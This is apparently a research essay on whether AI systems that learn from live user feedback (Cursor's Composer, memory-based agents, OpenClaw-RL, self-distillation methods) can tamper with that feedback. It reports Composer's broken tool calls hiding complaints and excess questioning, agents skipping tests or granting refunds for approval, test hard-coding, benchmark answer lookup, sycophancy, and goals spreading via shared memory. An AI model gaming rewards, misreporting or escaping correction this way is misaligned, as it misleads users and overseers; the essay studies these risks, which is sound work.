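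The broken calls resemble feedback tampering. Even if a user complained about the failure, the broken call kept her complaint out of the training data. Like the child who chooses which parent to ask in Armstrong and colleagues' example, Composer could affect which feedback it learned from. The match isn't exact, because Cursor's reward function stayed the same and the broken calls only affected which results reached the model. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

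Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

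This was gaming rather than tampering. Tab can safely hold back because showing nothing earns 0, but it still has a reason to make good suggestions because it earns more for one the user will probably accept. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Composer's reward differed. If bad edits lost points and good edits gained none, for example, asking a question would never be worse than editing.

The same habit could have raised the share of edits that users kept in Cursor's A/B test. Suppose users keep 90% of Composer's edits on 80 easy tasks and 40% on 20 risky ones, or 80 edits out of 100. If Composer instead asks questions on all the risky tasks, users keep 72 edits out of 80. The share kept rises from 80% to 90%, but Composer does less useful work. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the A/B test came before or after the fix, so this effect may account for some of the 2.28% increase.

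### Would users notice the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit a flaw at any stage from collecting data to computing rewards, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack becomes a "bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

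Their own examples give this argument little support. The broken tool calls kept users' reactions out of the training data, so complaints about those failures couldn't correct the model. Cursor found the excessive questions by tracking how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues mention no user complaints in either case. They also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but reward hacking is a problem because the reward may not do so.

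Users are most likely to catch failures that show up quickly, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose the woman with the customer records asks it for her sorting function, and the function silently drops every record with no date. It runs without crashing and the list looks right, so she keeps it. A month later, a customer asks why an invoice never came. By then, Cursor has long since rewarded Composer for the function and, at five hours a cycle, could have released more than 140 new checkpoints.

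She might also miss a security hole, a test that the agent had weakened until it passed, or duplicated code that will make her next change harder. If the agent talked her out of a difficult feature, she might think this was good advice, as the judge did in Williams and colleagues' experiments when the booking model discouraged people from travelling. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about coding questions, so this concern seems realistic. Inexperienced programmers would probably miss the most problems.

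Cursor's tests before each release could catch some of these problems, but only those that also occur in testing. Federico Cassano, who led the research on the later Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in each. He was talking about tricks the model tried in simulation, and he gave no figures. But a model that can tell the difference might also do well in simulated tests and behave worse with users.

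### What Cursor has reported since

Cursor has since published more about simulated tasks than about live training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes large-scale reinforcement learning in close imitations of the Cursor environment. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, including tasks in which the model has to restore a missing feature to a working program. It doesn't mention real-time reinforcement learning.

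Composer 2.5 found new ways around these tasks. In one task, it found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format and recovered part of a deleted function's definition. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library. Cursor discovered both with AI agents that monitored the training.

Cursor also introduced a more precise way to correct bad tool calls. When one call among hundreds goes wrong, the score for the whole task barely changes. Cursor adds a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond the same way without the hint.

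In June, Naman Jain reported in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* how often coding agents look up the answers to tests based on bugs that people have already fixed. When Cursor removed the projects' history and restricted internet access, the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study. On the same benchmark, an AI auditor found that another company's model, Opus 4.8, had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes.

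These results come from tests, so they don't show that users' reactions taught Composer to look up fixes. They do show a limit to what users can expose, since a programmer with a broken program would probably be happy with a fix the model found on the internet. Her reaction wouldn't reveal that the model had failed to work it out itself.

In a mid-2026 talk, Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, described a slower use of feedback (Robinson 2026, *Recursive Model Improvement*). Users' votes and comments, along with A/B tests between checkpoints, help Cursor decide which tests and training tasks to create. Some tests now cover when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a decision the user has confirmed, a judgement that Composer's earlier reward had distorted. Testing this separately makes such a problem easier to see.

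SpaceX has since bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. In July, Cursor said it had trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. A model can learn from such records without being rewarded for users' reactions. By November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, featured Grok 4.7 and no longer listed Composer in its models menu. These accounts don't show whether any Cursor model still learns from its users every few hours.

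### How close the three companies came to the conditions for tampering

The table rates the systems on the five conditions. Tab and Composer have separate columns because they differ in how much they can influence users and in how long they wait for feedback.

| Condition | GPT-4o update | Meta's Love reward | Cursor Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared setting | No, it learned from past votes | No, it trained against a fixed reward model | Yes | Yes |
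| Influence | Only after release | Only once users tried it | Slight | Yes |
| Return | Only through a successor | Only through a successor | Within about two hours | Within about five hours |
| Span | Single answers | Single answers | One or a few suggestions | Usually up to an hour |
| Discovery | Flattery, no known tampering | Gaming, no known tampering | Nothing reported | One hack close to tampering |

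User feedback reached training slowly at both OpenAI and Meta. Their models could influence users only after training, so any benefit would go to a later model that learned from those users' votes or hearts. OpenAI also withdrew its update after a few days, which left little time for reactions to it to affect a successor. These two cases are therefore good evidence that rewarding users' approval changes how a model behaves, but weak evidence about tampering.

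Cursor's Tab learns from users' reactions much faster, but it is probably less of a risk. It can't argue with programmers or flatter them, and suggesting a few lines of code gives it little opportunity to change their standards.

Composer came closest to meeting all five conditions. Its broken tool calls exploited a rule about which data to discard, and they brought a benefit within a single task without persuading anyone. A company that watched only for manipulation of its users would have missed them. Composer's training met the span condition much less well for slower kinds of influence, such as making a programmer dependent on the agent, because the feedback usually arrived within an hour.

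All three companies have shown interest in feedback over longer periods. OpenAI promised in its first statement to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding retention or trust, although they found retention can be much harder to predict than hearts. Jackson and colleagues are adapting their cycle to tasks that run for hours before getting a response, because they expect the user's verdict on finished work to be clearer than a reaction to a single edit.

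Feedback of this kind could penalise flattery that people grow tired of and code that fails a week later. But it would also cover a longer period, so a model could get more reward by making people dependent on it, as with the remark about the user's poor ear for tone. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations. That would strengthen the model's incentive to lower a team's standards, much as tuning a model to a single user would.

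## Can memory serve as a feedback channel while the weights stay fixed?

Cursor has to release a new checkpoint before a programmer's reaction can change how Composer behaves. An assistant with persistent memory, meaning notes it keeps between sessions, can change after a single conversation while its weights stay fixed. If users' approval affects which notes it keeps, their reactions can shape its later behaviour much as training would.

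### How a note changes later behaviour

*CHIME* (2026), a paper on agents that plan long tasks, sets out the cycle formally. The agent receives a task, x, and retrieves relevant notes from its memory, M. The model reads both and attempts the task, which produces a record of its actions, τ, and an outcome, s. An update rule, U, then writes the next version of the memory:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, τₜ, sₜ).

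The next task starts from the new memory, so the outcome of one task can affect later ones. The rule U is often a language model that summarises what happened. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that such a summary changes the system's lasting state.

The content of the notes makes a large difference. *User facts* are details, such as a person's job or preferred date format, that a system keeps because they seem likely to be useful later. *Lessons* are an agent's own notes on what worked. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examines research systems including Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank, both of which update their memories during use. *Tuned instructions* come from a program that rewrites an agent's standing instructions or workflow, tests the versions and keeps the highest-scoring one.

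Only tuned instructions involve an explicit optimiser, a procedure that searches for higher scores. Lessons can have a similar effect without any search, because the agent repeats whatever its notes describe as a success.

Companies have good reason to want models that can learn from feedback through memory. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned feedback on a series of 12 mixed tasks into memory files. It averaged 0.78, compared with 0.52 when it had neither memory nor feedback.

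### "The user was satisfied when I skipped the tests"

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a small fix. The project's tests take twenty minutes, so the agent skips them, and she thanks it for being quick. After the session, the agent writes down what went well: "The user was satisfied when I skipped the tests."

The note is true, but it omits that she was in a hurry and that the fix was trivial. On Monday she asks for a change to the payment code. The system retrieves the note because both tasks concern the same project, and the agent skips the tests again.

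Some made-up figures for 100 jobs show how approval could keep such a lesson in place.

| What the agent does | User approves at once | Approved work that breaks within a month | Approved work that still runs after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | 70 | 2 | 68 |
| Skips the tests | 85 | 20 | 65 |

Ranking the lessons in memory by immediate approval puts skipping the tests ahead of running them, 85 to 70, while ranking them by approval after a month would put running the tests ahead, 68 to 65. If the agent always follows the top lesson, it stops gathering evidence about the alternative, so the error can last. All of this can happen even if the model does not have approval as a goal.

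The agent here is gaming a measure that rewards speed. A different note, "The user stops asking about tests when I tell her they passed", would lead to input tampering.

An agent can also learn from far less data through memory than through training. One user might never give enough ratings to train a model on what she responds to, but an agent can write a lesson to memory after one conversation. Infrequent ratings are therefore less of an obstacle, although many lessons will record coincidences.

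Notes can also lengthen the period over which a model sees the effects of its replies. A model that reads six months of notes could see that a user came back more often after hearing that she had a poor ear for tone. Training on single replies would select against that remark.

### Feedback loops within one session

Researchers had already described a shorter version of this loop, called *in-context reward hacking*. A model acts, reads feedback on the result and tries again. With no change to its weights, it can come to exploit vague or wrong feedback and drift from what its developers trained it to do. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to several papers from 2024, including work by Pan and colleagues.

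Chen and colleagues tested this on 184 programming problems. For each one, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so no correct program could pass either. The model wrote a program, saw one test it had failed, and revised its work up to eight times. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

GPT-5's success rate fell from 82% to 71% after the first revision, then recovered to 78% by the end because the model often reversed a bad change when it next saw a correct test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 69% to 51%, although the model kept improving on the original problems. Both models date from 2025, so these figures may not hold for newer ones.

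Hard-coding the wrong answer was relatively rare. More often, the model seemed to conclude that it had misread the problem, and wrote a program that solved a different one. Anyone who trusted the tests might do the same, so "reward hacking" may be too harsh a name for much of this behaviour. But reinforcement learning made the behaviour more common. In Qwen3 8B, a small model, it raised the number of revisions in which the model gave in to a wrong test from 229 to 855, of which 435 were hard-coded. When the researchers included wrong tests in the training data, the number was only 85.

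These errors disappeared when the session ended. Lessons can carry them into the next one.

### What agents repeat once it has won approval

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 40 cases they wrote about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, they gave the model records of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had scored well, even though it now harmed the user or the company. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. Without the records, none of the models did anything unsafe.

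The researchers had written the misleading pattern into those records, so the models didn't have to discover it. In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then started treating refunds as a way to get high ratings. This agent found the shortcut itself, and it seems to have needed only one rating to do so, though this was a single run with few test requests.

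Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, isolated the effect of feedback more cleanly. They planted misleading notes in agents' memories and asked three related questions in a row, storing each answer. In one version, they also stored reactions from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful advice. By the third question, this feedback had raised the rate of unsafe answers by 2 to 9 percentage points in six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. The planted notes had already pushed the rates to around 80% or 90%, which left little room for a larger effect. The memory kept every answer, and the feedback served only as a label for the model to read, although Xie and colleagues describe it as selection pressure. A memory that discarded criticised answers might have a stronger effect.

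An explicit search can do damage even when no user is involved. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to improve an agent's workflow over 20 rounds, scoring each version on coding problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers and combined them into one. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. The agent had no way to influence its score, so this was a side effect of the search and not tampering.

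### Does remembering a user make a model more agreeable?

Storing facts about a user involves no ranking by approval, but it may still encourage sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

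| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

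In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in it.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) blame how memory systems choose what to keep. They work at Writer, an AI vendor, and tested three other companies' memory products on invented conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation, and between 18% and 41% of the time when it could read only the notes a memory product had extracted. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

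The notes often recorded the user's belief but not the assistant's objection. With the memory product Mem0, the rate of moral sycophancy was 44% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake, 42% when it had challenged the mistake, and 7% when the user had accepted the correction. Memory could also help when the user's belief was right, as models with the notes corrected between 72% and 87% of their wrong answers to moral questions.

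The largest of these studies, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each from a particular fictional person and written to draw the model's agreement. It counted only agreement with claims the model should have challenged. Adding that person's profile raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the content of the profile mattered. Placing a long, unrelated conversation between the profile and the message roughly halved the profile's effect.

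These studies show that memory can change how a model treats a user. They don't show selection by approval, because users' reactions didn't affect what the memory kept. A company could introduce that selection by using an A/B test to choose between memory systems. If users prefer agreement, the test might favour a system that drops the assistant's corrections, even if nobody designed it to drop them.

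### Notes that people can read, and agents can copy

Written notes have advantages over weight updates. People can read and delete them, and the underlying model remains the one that the developer tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much more severe when a system can drift without limit and nobody can interpret the changes.

Reading the notes won't always reveal a problem. "The user was satisfied when I skipped the tests" would worry most engineers, but "This user prefers quick, decisive help" could lead to the same behaviour. Xie and colleagues deliberately wrote misleading notes that were mostly accurate but left out a warning. They then gave agents safety instructions and a tool for correcting their memories. In the third round with biased feedback, unsafe answers from the model Qwen3-235B fell from 83% to 27% on ordinary questions,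 but only from 90% to 82% on tasks that used other software. Shao and colleagues told models to treat memories as references and decide independently, which reduced unsafe behaviour from 72% to 51% of cases.

Tests before release can also miss the later effects of memory. A developer can invent a large set of notes but can't easily imitate months of real events in which each note influenced the next. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that agents with memory gave more unsafe responses than an agent without it when handling the same emails, though the paper doesn't treat this comparison as causal evidence.

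Memory is more worrying when the agent writes to it directly, because a model with goals of its own could leave instructions for later sessions. If agents share a memory, one bad note can affect several of them. G-Memory, another research system, lets a team of agents build a shared memory, and several copies of Claude Code can work from the same instruction file. Some systems also train stored experience into the weights, and deleting a note then no longer removes its effect.

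### Could goals spread through shared memory?

The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen argues that shared memory could spread some goals much more readily than others. Suppose one copy of a model develops the goal of having long-term influence. It then has a reason to write notes that give later copies the same goal, because those copies would help it succeed, whereas a copy whose only goal is to finish today's task has no reason to do this. Goals like long-term influence could therefore become common even if they rarely arise, and Mallen thinks most of them are dangerous. If a product runs 10,000 sessions a day from one shared memory, a single persuasive note could reach all of the next day's sessions.

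A note can reach a session without changing the model's goals, because the model can read it and ignore it. Developers can also search written notes for suspicious instructions and delete them everywhere at once. But text is much easier to copy than weights, so an agent that keeps its goals in a few files could start new agents with those files without stealing the model.

The documented cases are less direct because people carried the text from one chat to another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a report by Adele Lopez on "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuaded users to start them in other chats, share prompts that produced them and post descriptions of them online. The post describes direct spread through shared memory as a future risk and gives no example of a goal that has spread that way.

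### Which conditions does memory meet?

If the notes count as part of the policy, a model with fixed weights can get a return from users' reactions. Counting them seems reasonable, because the user deals with the model and its notes together, and both determine the answer.

| Condition | User facts | Lessons | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared setting | No, nothing computes a score | Yes, if users' reactions shape the notes | Only if live users supply the score |
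| Influence | On the user, but not on a score | Yes | Only if live users supply the score |
| Return | No | Yes, through the notes | Yes, through the instructions |
| Span | None | Usually one task, longer if the agent reviews old notes | As long as the period being scored |
| Discovery | No score to exploit | One rating was enough in a simulation | The search tries variants for the agent |

Lessons come closest to meeting all five conditions, but so far there is evidence only of gaming, not tampering. The customer-service agent got high ratings by giving the company's money to simulated customers, who had good reason to be pleased. It would have been tampering if the agent had learned to mislead customers about their refunds or to request ratings only from those it had paid.

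## Which other current systems come close to the classic conditions?

When an agent stores a bad lesson as a note, someone can find the note and delete it. Several research systems from 2026 instead use the same kind of experience to update the model's weights, in one case after only sixteen replies. These systems differ in how quickly they update and whose behaviour the update changes. The most important difference for tampering is how they judge whether a reply was good, because that determines whether the model can gain by influencing a person.

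### An agent that trains while someone uses it

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that works on a person's own computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a training loop to it. The model runs on a server and answers requests from the user's device. Each new request also includes whatever followed the previous reply, such as a message from the user or the output of a command, and the system treats this as evidence about that reply.

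A judge, also a language model, reads the reply and what followed, then scores the reply +1, −1 or 0. For example, a repeated question suggests dissatisfaction, and a passing test suggests success. Wang and colleagues call this the *evaluative* signal. It covers every reply the judge can score but reduces each one to a single number.

Some reactions also explain what the assistant should have done. If a user writes that it should have checked the file first, the judge condenses the complaint into a short hint. The model then processes the original request again with the hint attached, which changes the probabilities it gives to each next token. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards those it gives with the hint. This *directive* signal contains much more detail than a vote, but a reaction such as "thanks, looks good" provides no hint.

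Each update gives the two signals equal weight. Because a vague hint can destabilise training, the judge writes three hints and the system picks the one that least changes the model's most likely tokens. The system also limits how much a hint can affect any single token. Training starts whenever sixteen new samples have arrived, and the model keeps answering requests in the meantime.

### Three simulated users with simple tastes

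The test of the personal assistant used a language model, Qwen3-32B, instead of people to play three users. They gave the assistant work based on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, so he objected to bold text and numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading and rejected anything shorter than 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!".

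The users didn't reveal these preferences in their opening messages. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the assistant's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. They compared their method with each signal alone and with two memory systems, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Sessions needed, one model for all three users | Sessions needed, a separate model for each |
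|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training the weights was clearly faster than storing notes when the three users shared a model, but not otherwise. For the student alone, Mem0, which stores notes, needed 13.4 sessions, while the full training method needed 19.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing helped because the three users' aims were linked.

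The users' standards were too simple to show whether the assistant's work improved. The teaching assistant, for example, would be as satisfied with padding as with careful grading. The student's preference raises a different problem. An assistant that learns it perfectly learns to help him hide his use of AI, and his feedback rewards this regardless of what his teacher would think.

OpenClaw-RL clearly meets the conditions of shared setting, influence and return, because users' reactions to its replies soon update its weights. But the span is very short, because each reply to a user earns credit only for what immediately follows. Training would therefore tend to discourage slower strategies, such as the remark about a user's poor ear for tone. For longer tasks in cloud environments, OpenClaw-RL also rewards each step based on the final outcome. This extends the span, but those tests had no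 users to influence.

The design may also let a model avoid bad scores. The last reply in a conversation has no next message, so it apparently gets no vote. A model likely to fail could keep a complaint out of its training data by ending the conversation, much as Composer did with broken tool calls. The judge also reads the reply itself, so the model might sway it by falsely claiming that the user had already approved the work. Wang and colleagues report neither behaviour. They instead discuss the danger that users might corrupt the model with misleading corrections, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data.

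### Learning from a complaint without scoring it

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses neither votes nor a separate judge. The method, a form of self-distillation, trains a model to behave as it would have if it had known what the user would write next.

Suppose a model has answered a conversation x with a reply y, and the user then sends a message o. The method gives the model the user's message and recalculates the probability of each token in the original reply. The update for token i depends on

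Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the token. A positive value makes the token more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that she wanted only one word. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra token from 0.5 to 0.1. The token's value is then log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, so training discourages it. If another message raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the value would be about +0.47.

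The researchers tested this on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With a random sample of conversations it rose only to 50.7%, and the model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but also got somewhat worse at the hard questions.

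These users were real, but they had been talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not to the models in training. To test live learning, the researchers used simulated users, including one that preferred short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, the updated model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95% of the time. The same language model played the user and judged the answers, so this is weak evidence about what a person would prefer.

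### Does it matter whether there is a scalar reward?

A scalar reward is a single number that says how good an outcome was. Self-distillation doesn't compute one, which might seem to take away anything a model could tamper with. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model,

log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r is the user's hidden reward for the reply and Z is a normalising term. Under those assumptions, the method implicitly trains the model to maximise what the user would reward.

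The false bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiments show what could go wrong. A model falsely says it has booked a hotel room, and the user believes it and thanks it. After seeing her thanks, the model would probably give its false statement a higher probability, so the update would strengthen the lie. Misleading the user would therefore change the training signal, even though nothing scored the conversation.

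Messages unrelated to the previous reply produce almost no update. This protects the model from noise, such as a user asking "What is 27\*4?" after requesting an email. Sometimes a change of topic slightly reinforces the previous reply. A model could therefore escape correction by steering the user to a new topic after a mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that the method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback when it reviews its reply.

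*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) examines a related difficulty: one message may call for several changes that belong in different situations, or for no lasting change at all. A model that learned the right scope for each change would not shorten everyone's legal advice because one user disliked long emails. Learning scope could also make it easier for a model to target particular users, since a model that encourages only the gamblers who respond with positive feedback has learned to limit a behaviour to the situations in which feedback supports it.

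### Lessons from games and rules from a verifier

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines notes with weight updates. A model writes general lessons from its attempts at a task, and is then trained to act without these notes as it would with them. The researchers call this reward-free, but they also write that the model with the notes "serves as an effective reward model". Nobody has to score an outcome, but the notes determine which behaviour training favours, and the researchers instruct the model to write down "winning strategies".

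The tests used two small text games, with no human users. In a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-4B-Instruct succeeded 7.5% of the time at first, 18.2% with the notes in its context, and 21.4% after training built the notes into its weights. Dong and colleagues always kept the last checkpoint instead of choosing the best one, so this experiment had no outer loop to reward slower effects.

A winning strategy is usually harmless in a game, but with a person it could be a way of managing them, like the note about telling a programmer that her tests had passed.

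*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", uses a scalar reward in two of its three versions. It puts the training loop behind an ordinary chat interface. The system stores recent conversations with their rewards, reuses them for several updates, and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server can reload during use.

The test used 100 scenarios in which another language model tried to talk the assistant into breaking its instructions, and a verifier checked whether the assistant had followed them. The untrained assistant followed them in 27.2% of cases, and showing it earlier examples lowered this to 24.1%. Training on scalar rewards raised the rate to 49.0% with the better of two algorithms, and self-distillation from text feedback raised it to 75.2%.

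The scalar versions of CLaaS are less exposed to tampering than self-distillation from users' messages. The attacker has no say in the reward, so the assistant gains nothing by pleasing or persuading the attacker unless it can also fool the verifier. This suggests that the form of the feedback matters much less than who or what produces it. Fallah and colleagues hope to eventually train entirely on signals from the environment, including text and language models' judgments. If those signals included users' messages, influencing a user could again affect training.

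Weight updates may supplement notes instead of replacing them. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that adapting the model's context gave the largest single gain across four benchmarks, but that reinforcement learning improved the average further. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues for notes on practical grounds, because every weight update needs training equipment and a new round of safety checks. One of its models raised its success rate from 24.8% to 39.7% with fixed weights and a store of lessons from corrections.

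### What reaches companies' models from their customers

A start-up called Trajectory already sells a platform that retrains AI models on data from their use, according to Inc. Russia. Customers connect an open model to their own software, collect data on how well the model performs, and let the platform retrain it automatically. The legal AI company Harvey uses the platform to teach models contract analysis, and Rogo uses it to teach them to value businesses. Trajectory's founders say people keep control of the training, and consider this much safer than unsupervised self-improvement.

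Inc. Russia doesn't report how often the models change or what counts as good performance, though both matter a great deal here. A lawyer may approve a contract with a flaw that causes a dispute two years later, so a reward based on her approval would favour clauses that look sound. If the platform waited for disputes instead, it would have very little to learn from.

Behdin and colleagues point out that most providers of large language models still train on fixed datasets and release new models every few months. Consumer chats can enter those datasets, and users' votes on the chats can become a reward, as in OpenAI's 2025 update, but only for a later model. The WildChat experiment used reactions to two OpenAI models to train models from different families, so GPT-4 could not have benefited from anything it did to please its users.

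A laboratory may have permission to train on consumer chats without using them as a live reward channel. It could train a model to imitate the assistant's answers, train it on users' reactions, or search the chats for topics on which it needs more data. Only training on reactions directly favours whatever won users' approval. The methods can also affect performance very differently. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, whereas learning from users' reactions to the same kind of answers raised it.

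### Recommenders and companions

Recommender systems are an older comparison, since many learn from clicks and other engagement after release. It is harder to establish whether they have changed people's preferences. Behdin and colleagues assert that recommender systems do this but give no measurements. Everitt and colleagues mention only a hypothesis about users' emotions. Krueger and colleagues' simulated users changed partly because the researchers had programmed them to.

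This makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that a real product relied on it. If a user's clicks become more predictable, the system may have learned what she already liked, or her tastes may have changed for other reasons. To isolate the system's influence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different recommenders for a long time and measure their preferences outside the product.

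Even a clear effect on users wouldn't prove that training had selected for it. Researchers would also need to compare two recommenders that differ only in how much credit training assigns to later engagement. If both changed users equally, the change would look like a side effect.

A companion chatbot tuned for retention would come closer to the classic conditions. It writes its own messages instead of choosing among other people's posts, and it may remember what a user fears or misses. A reward for return visits would also cover a longer time span, and it could as easily teach the chatbot to say it felt abandoned as to give useful advice.

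Meta's reward for hearts had some of its largest effects in companionship, but it made the models say goodbye more often. A reward for long conversations would probably discourage that. The risk from a companion therefore depends on what its company measures and how long the company waits before assigning credit.

### The argument for continuing to learn

Behdin and colleagues argue that fixing a system at release has dangers too. They use the term *measurable deployment* for cases where a system still receives feedback but cannot learn everything it needs beforehand. Its surroundings may change on their own or because of its actions, its operators may change their goals, and it may meet situations that were not in its training. A fixed system then gets worse until someone intervenes.

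Their best example outside language models is Lyft's 2021 system for matching drivers with passengers, which learned from live results. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches available next. The system let drivers complete millions more rides a year, added over $30 million in annual revenue and shortened waits. It had an incentive to account for effects beyond the current ride, but influencing where drivers end up is part of its job.

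They also answer the objection that a fixed model is safer because developers can test it thoroughly. They argue that those tests become less relevant as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version in case learning goes wrong. Lyft also alternated between matching systems and compared the results. This kind of test detects quick effects well, but if one version slowly makes people dependent, some of those people will be using the other version after each switch.

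The argument assumes that the feedback "can be trusted". Behdin and colleagues give click-through rates, revenue and acceptance of suggestions as examples of reliable feedback. These figures can be accurate and still become poor guides once a model learns to affect them. The argument is therefore strongest for worn machinery and changing traffic, where the system cannot persuade anyone to give it a better score, and weaker for an assistant whose reward depends on the person it is talking to.

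The table compares these systems with ChatGPT's 2025 update, Cursor's models and agents that store lessons. It rates recommenders and companions as types of product, because companies can train them in different ways.

| System | Shared setting | Influence on feedback | Return | Span | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | No | Only after release | Only through a successor | One answer | Flattery, no known tampering |
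| Cursor Tab | Yes | Slight | About two hours | One or a few suggestions | Nothing reported |
| Cursor Composer | Yes | Yes | About five hours | Usually up to an hour | One hack close to tampering |
| Agents that store lessons | Yes, if reactions shape the notes | Yes | As soon as the agent reads the note | Usually one task | Gaming in a simulation |
| OpenClaw-RL, personal assistant | Yes | Yes | After sixteen samples | Next message | Nothing reported |
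| Self-distillation from live messages | Yes | Yes | After the next message | Next message | Nothing reported |
| Self-distillation from WildChat logs | No | None during training | To a different model | Next message | Nothing reported |
| Online Experiential Learning | Yes, in games | Through moves in the game | Next training round | Several games, through notes | Nothing reported |
| CLaaS | Yes | Only by fooling the verifier | During use | One scenario | Nothing reported |
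| Trajectory | Yes, through customers' software | Depends on the measure, undisclosed | Undisclosed interval | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
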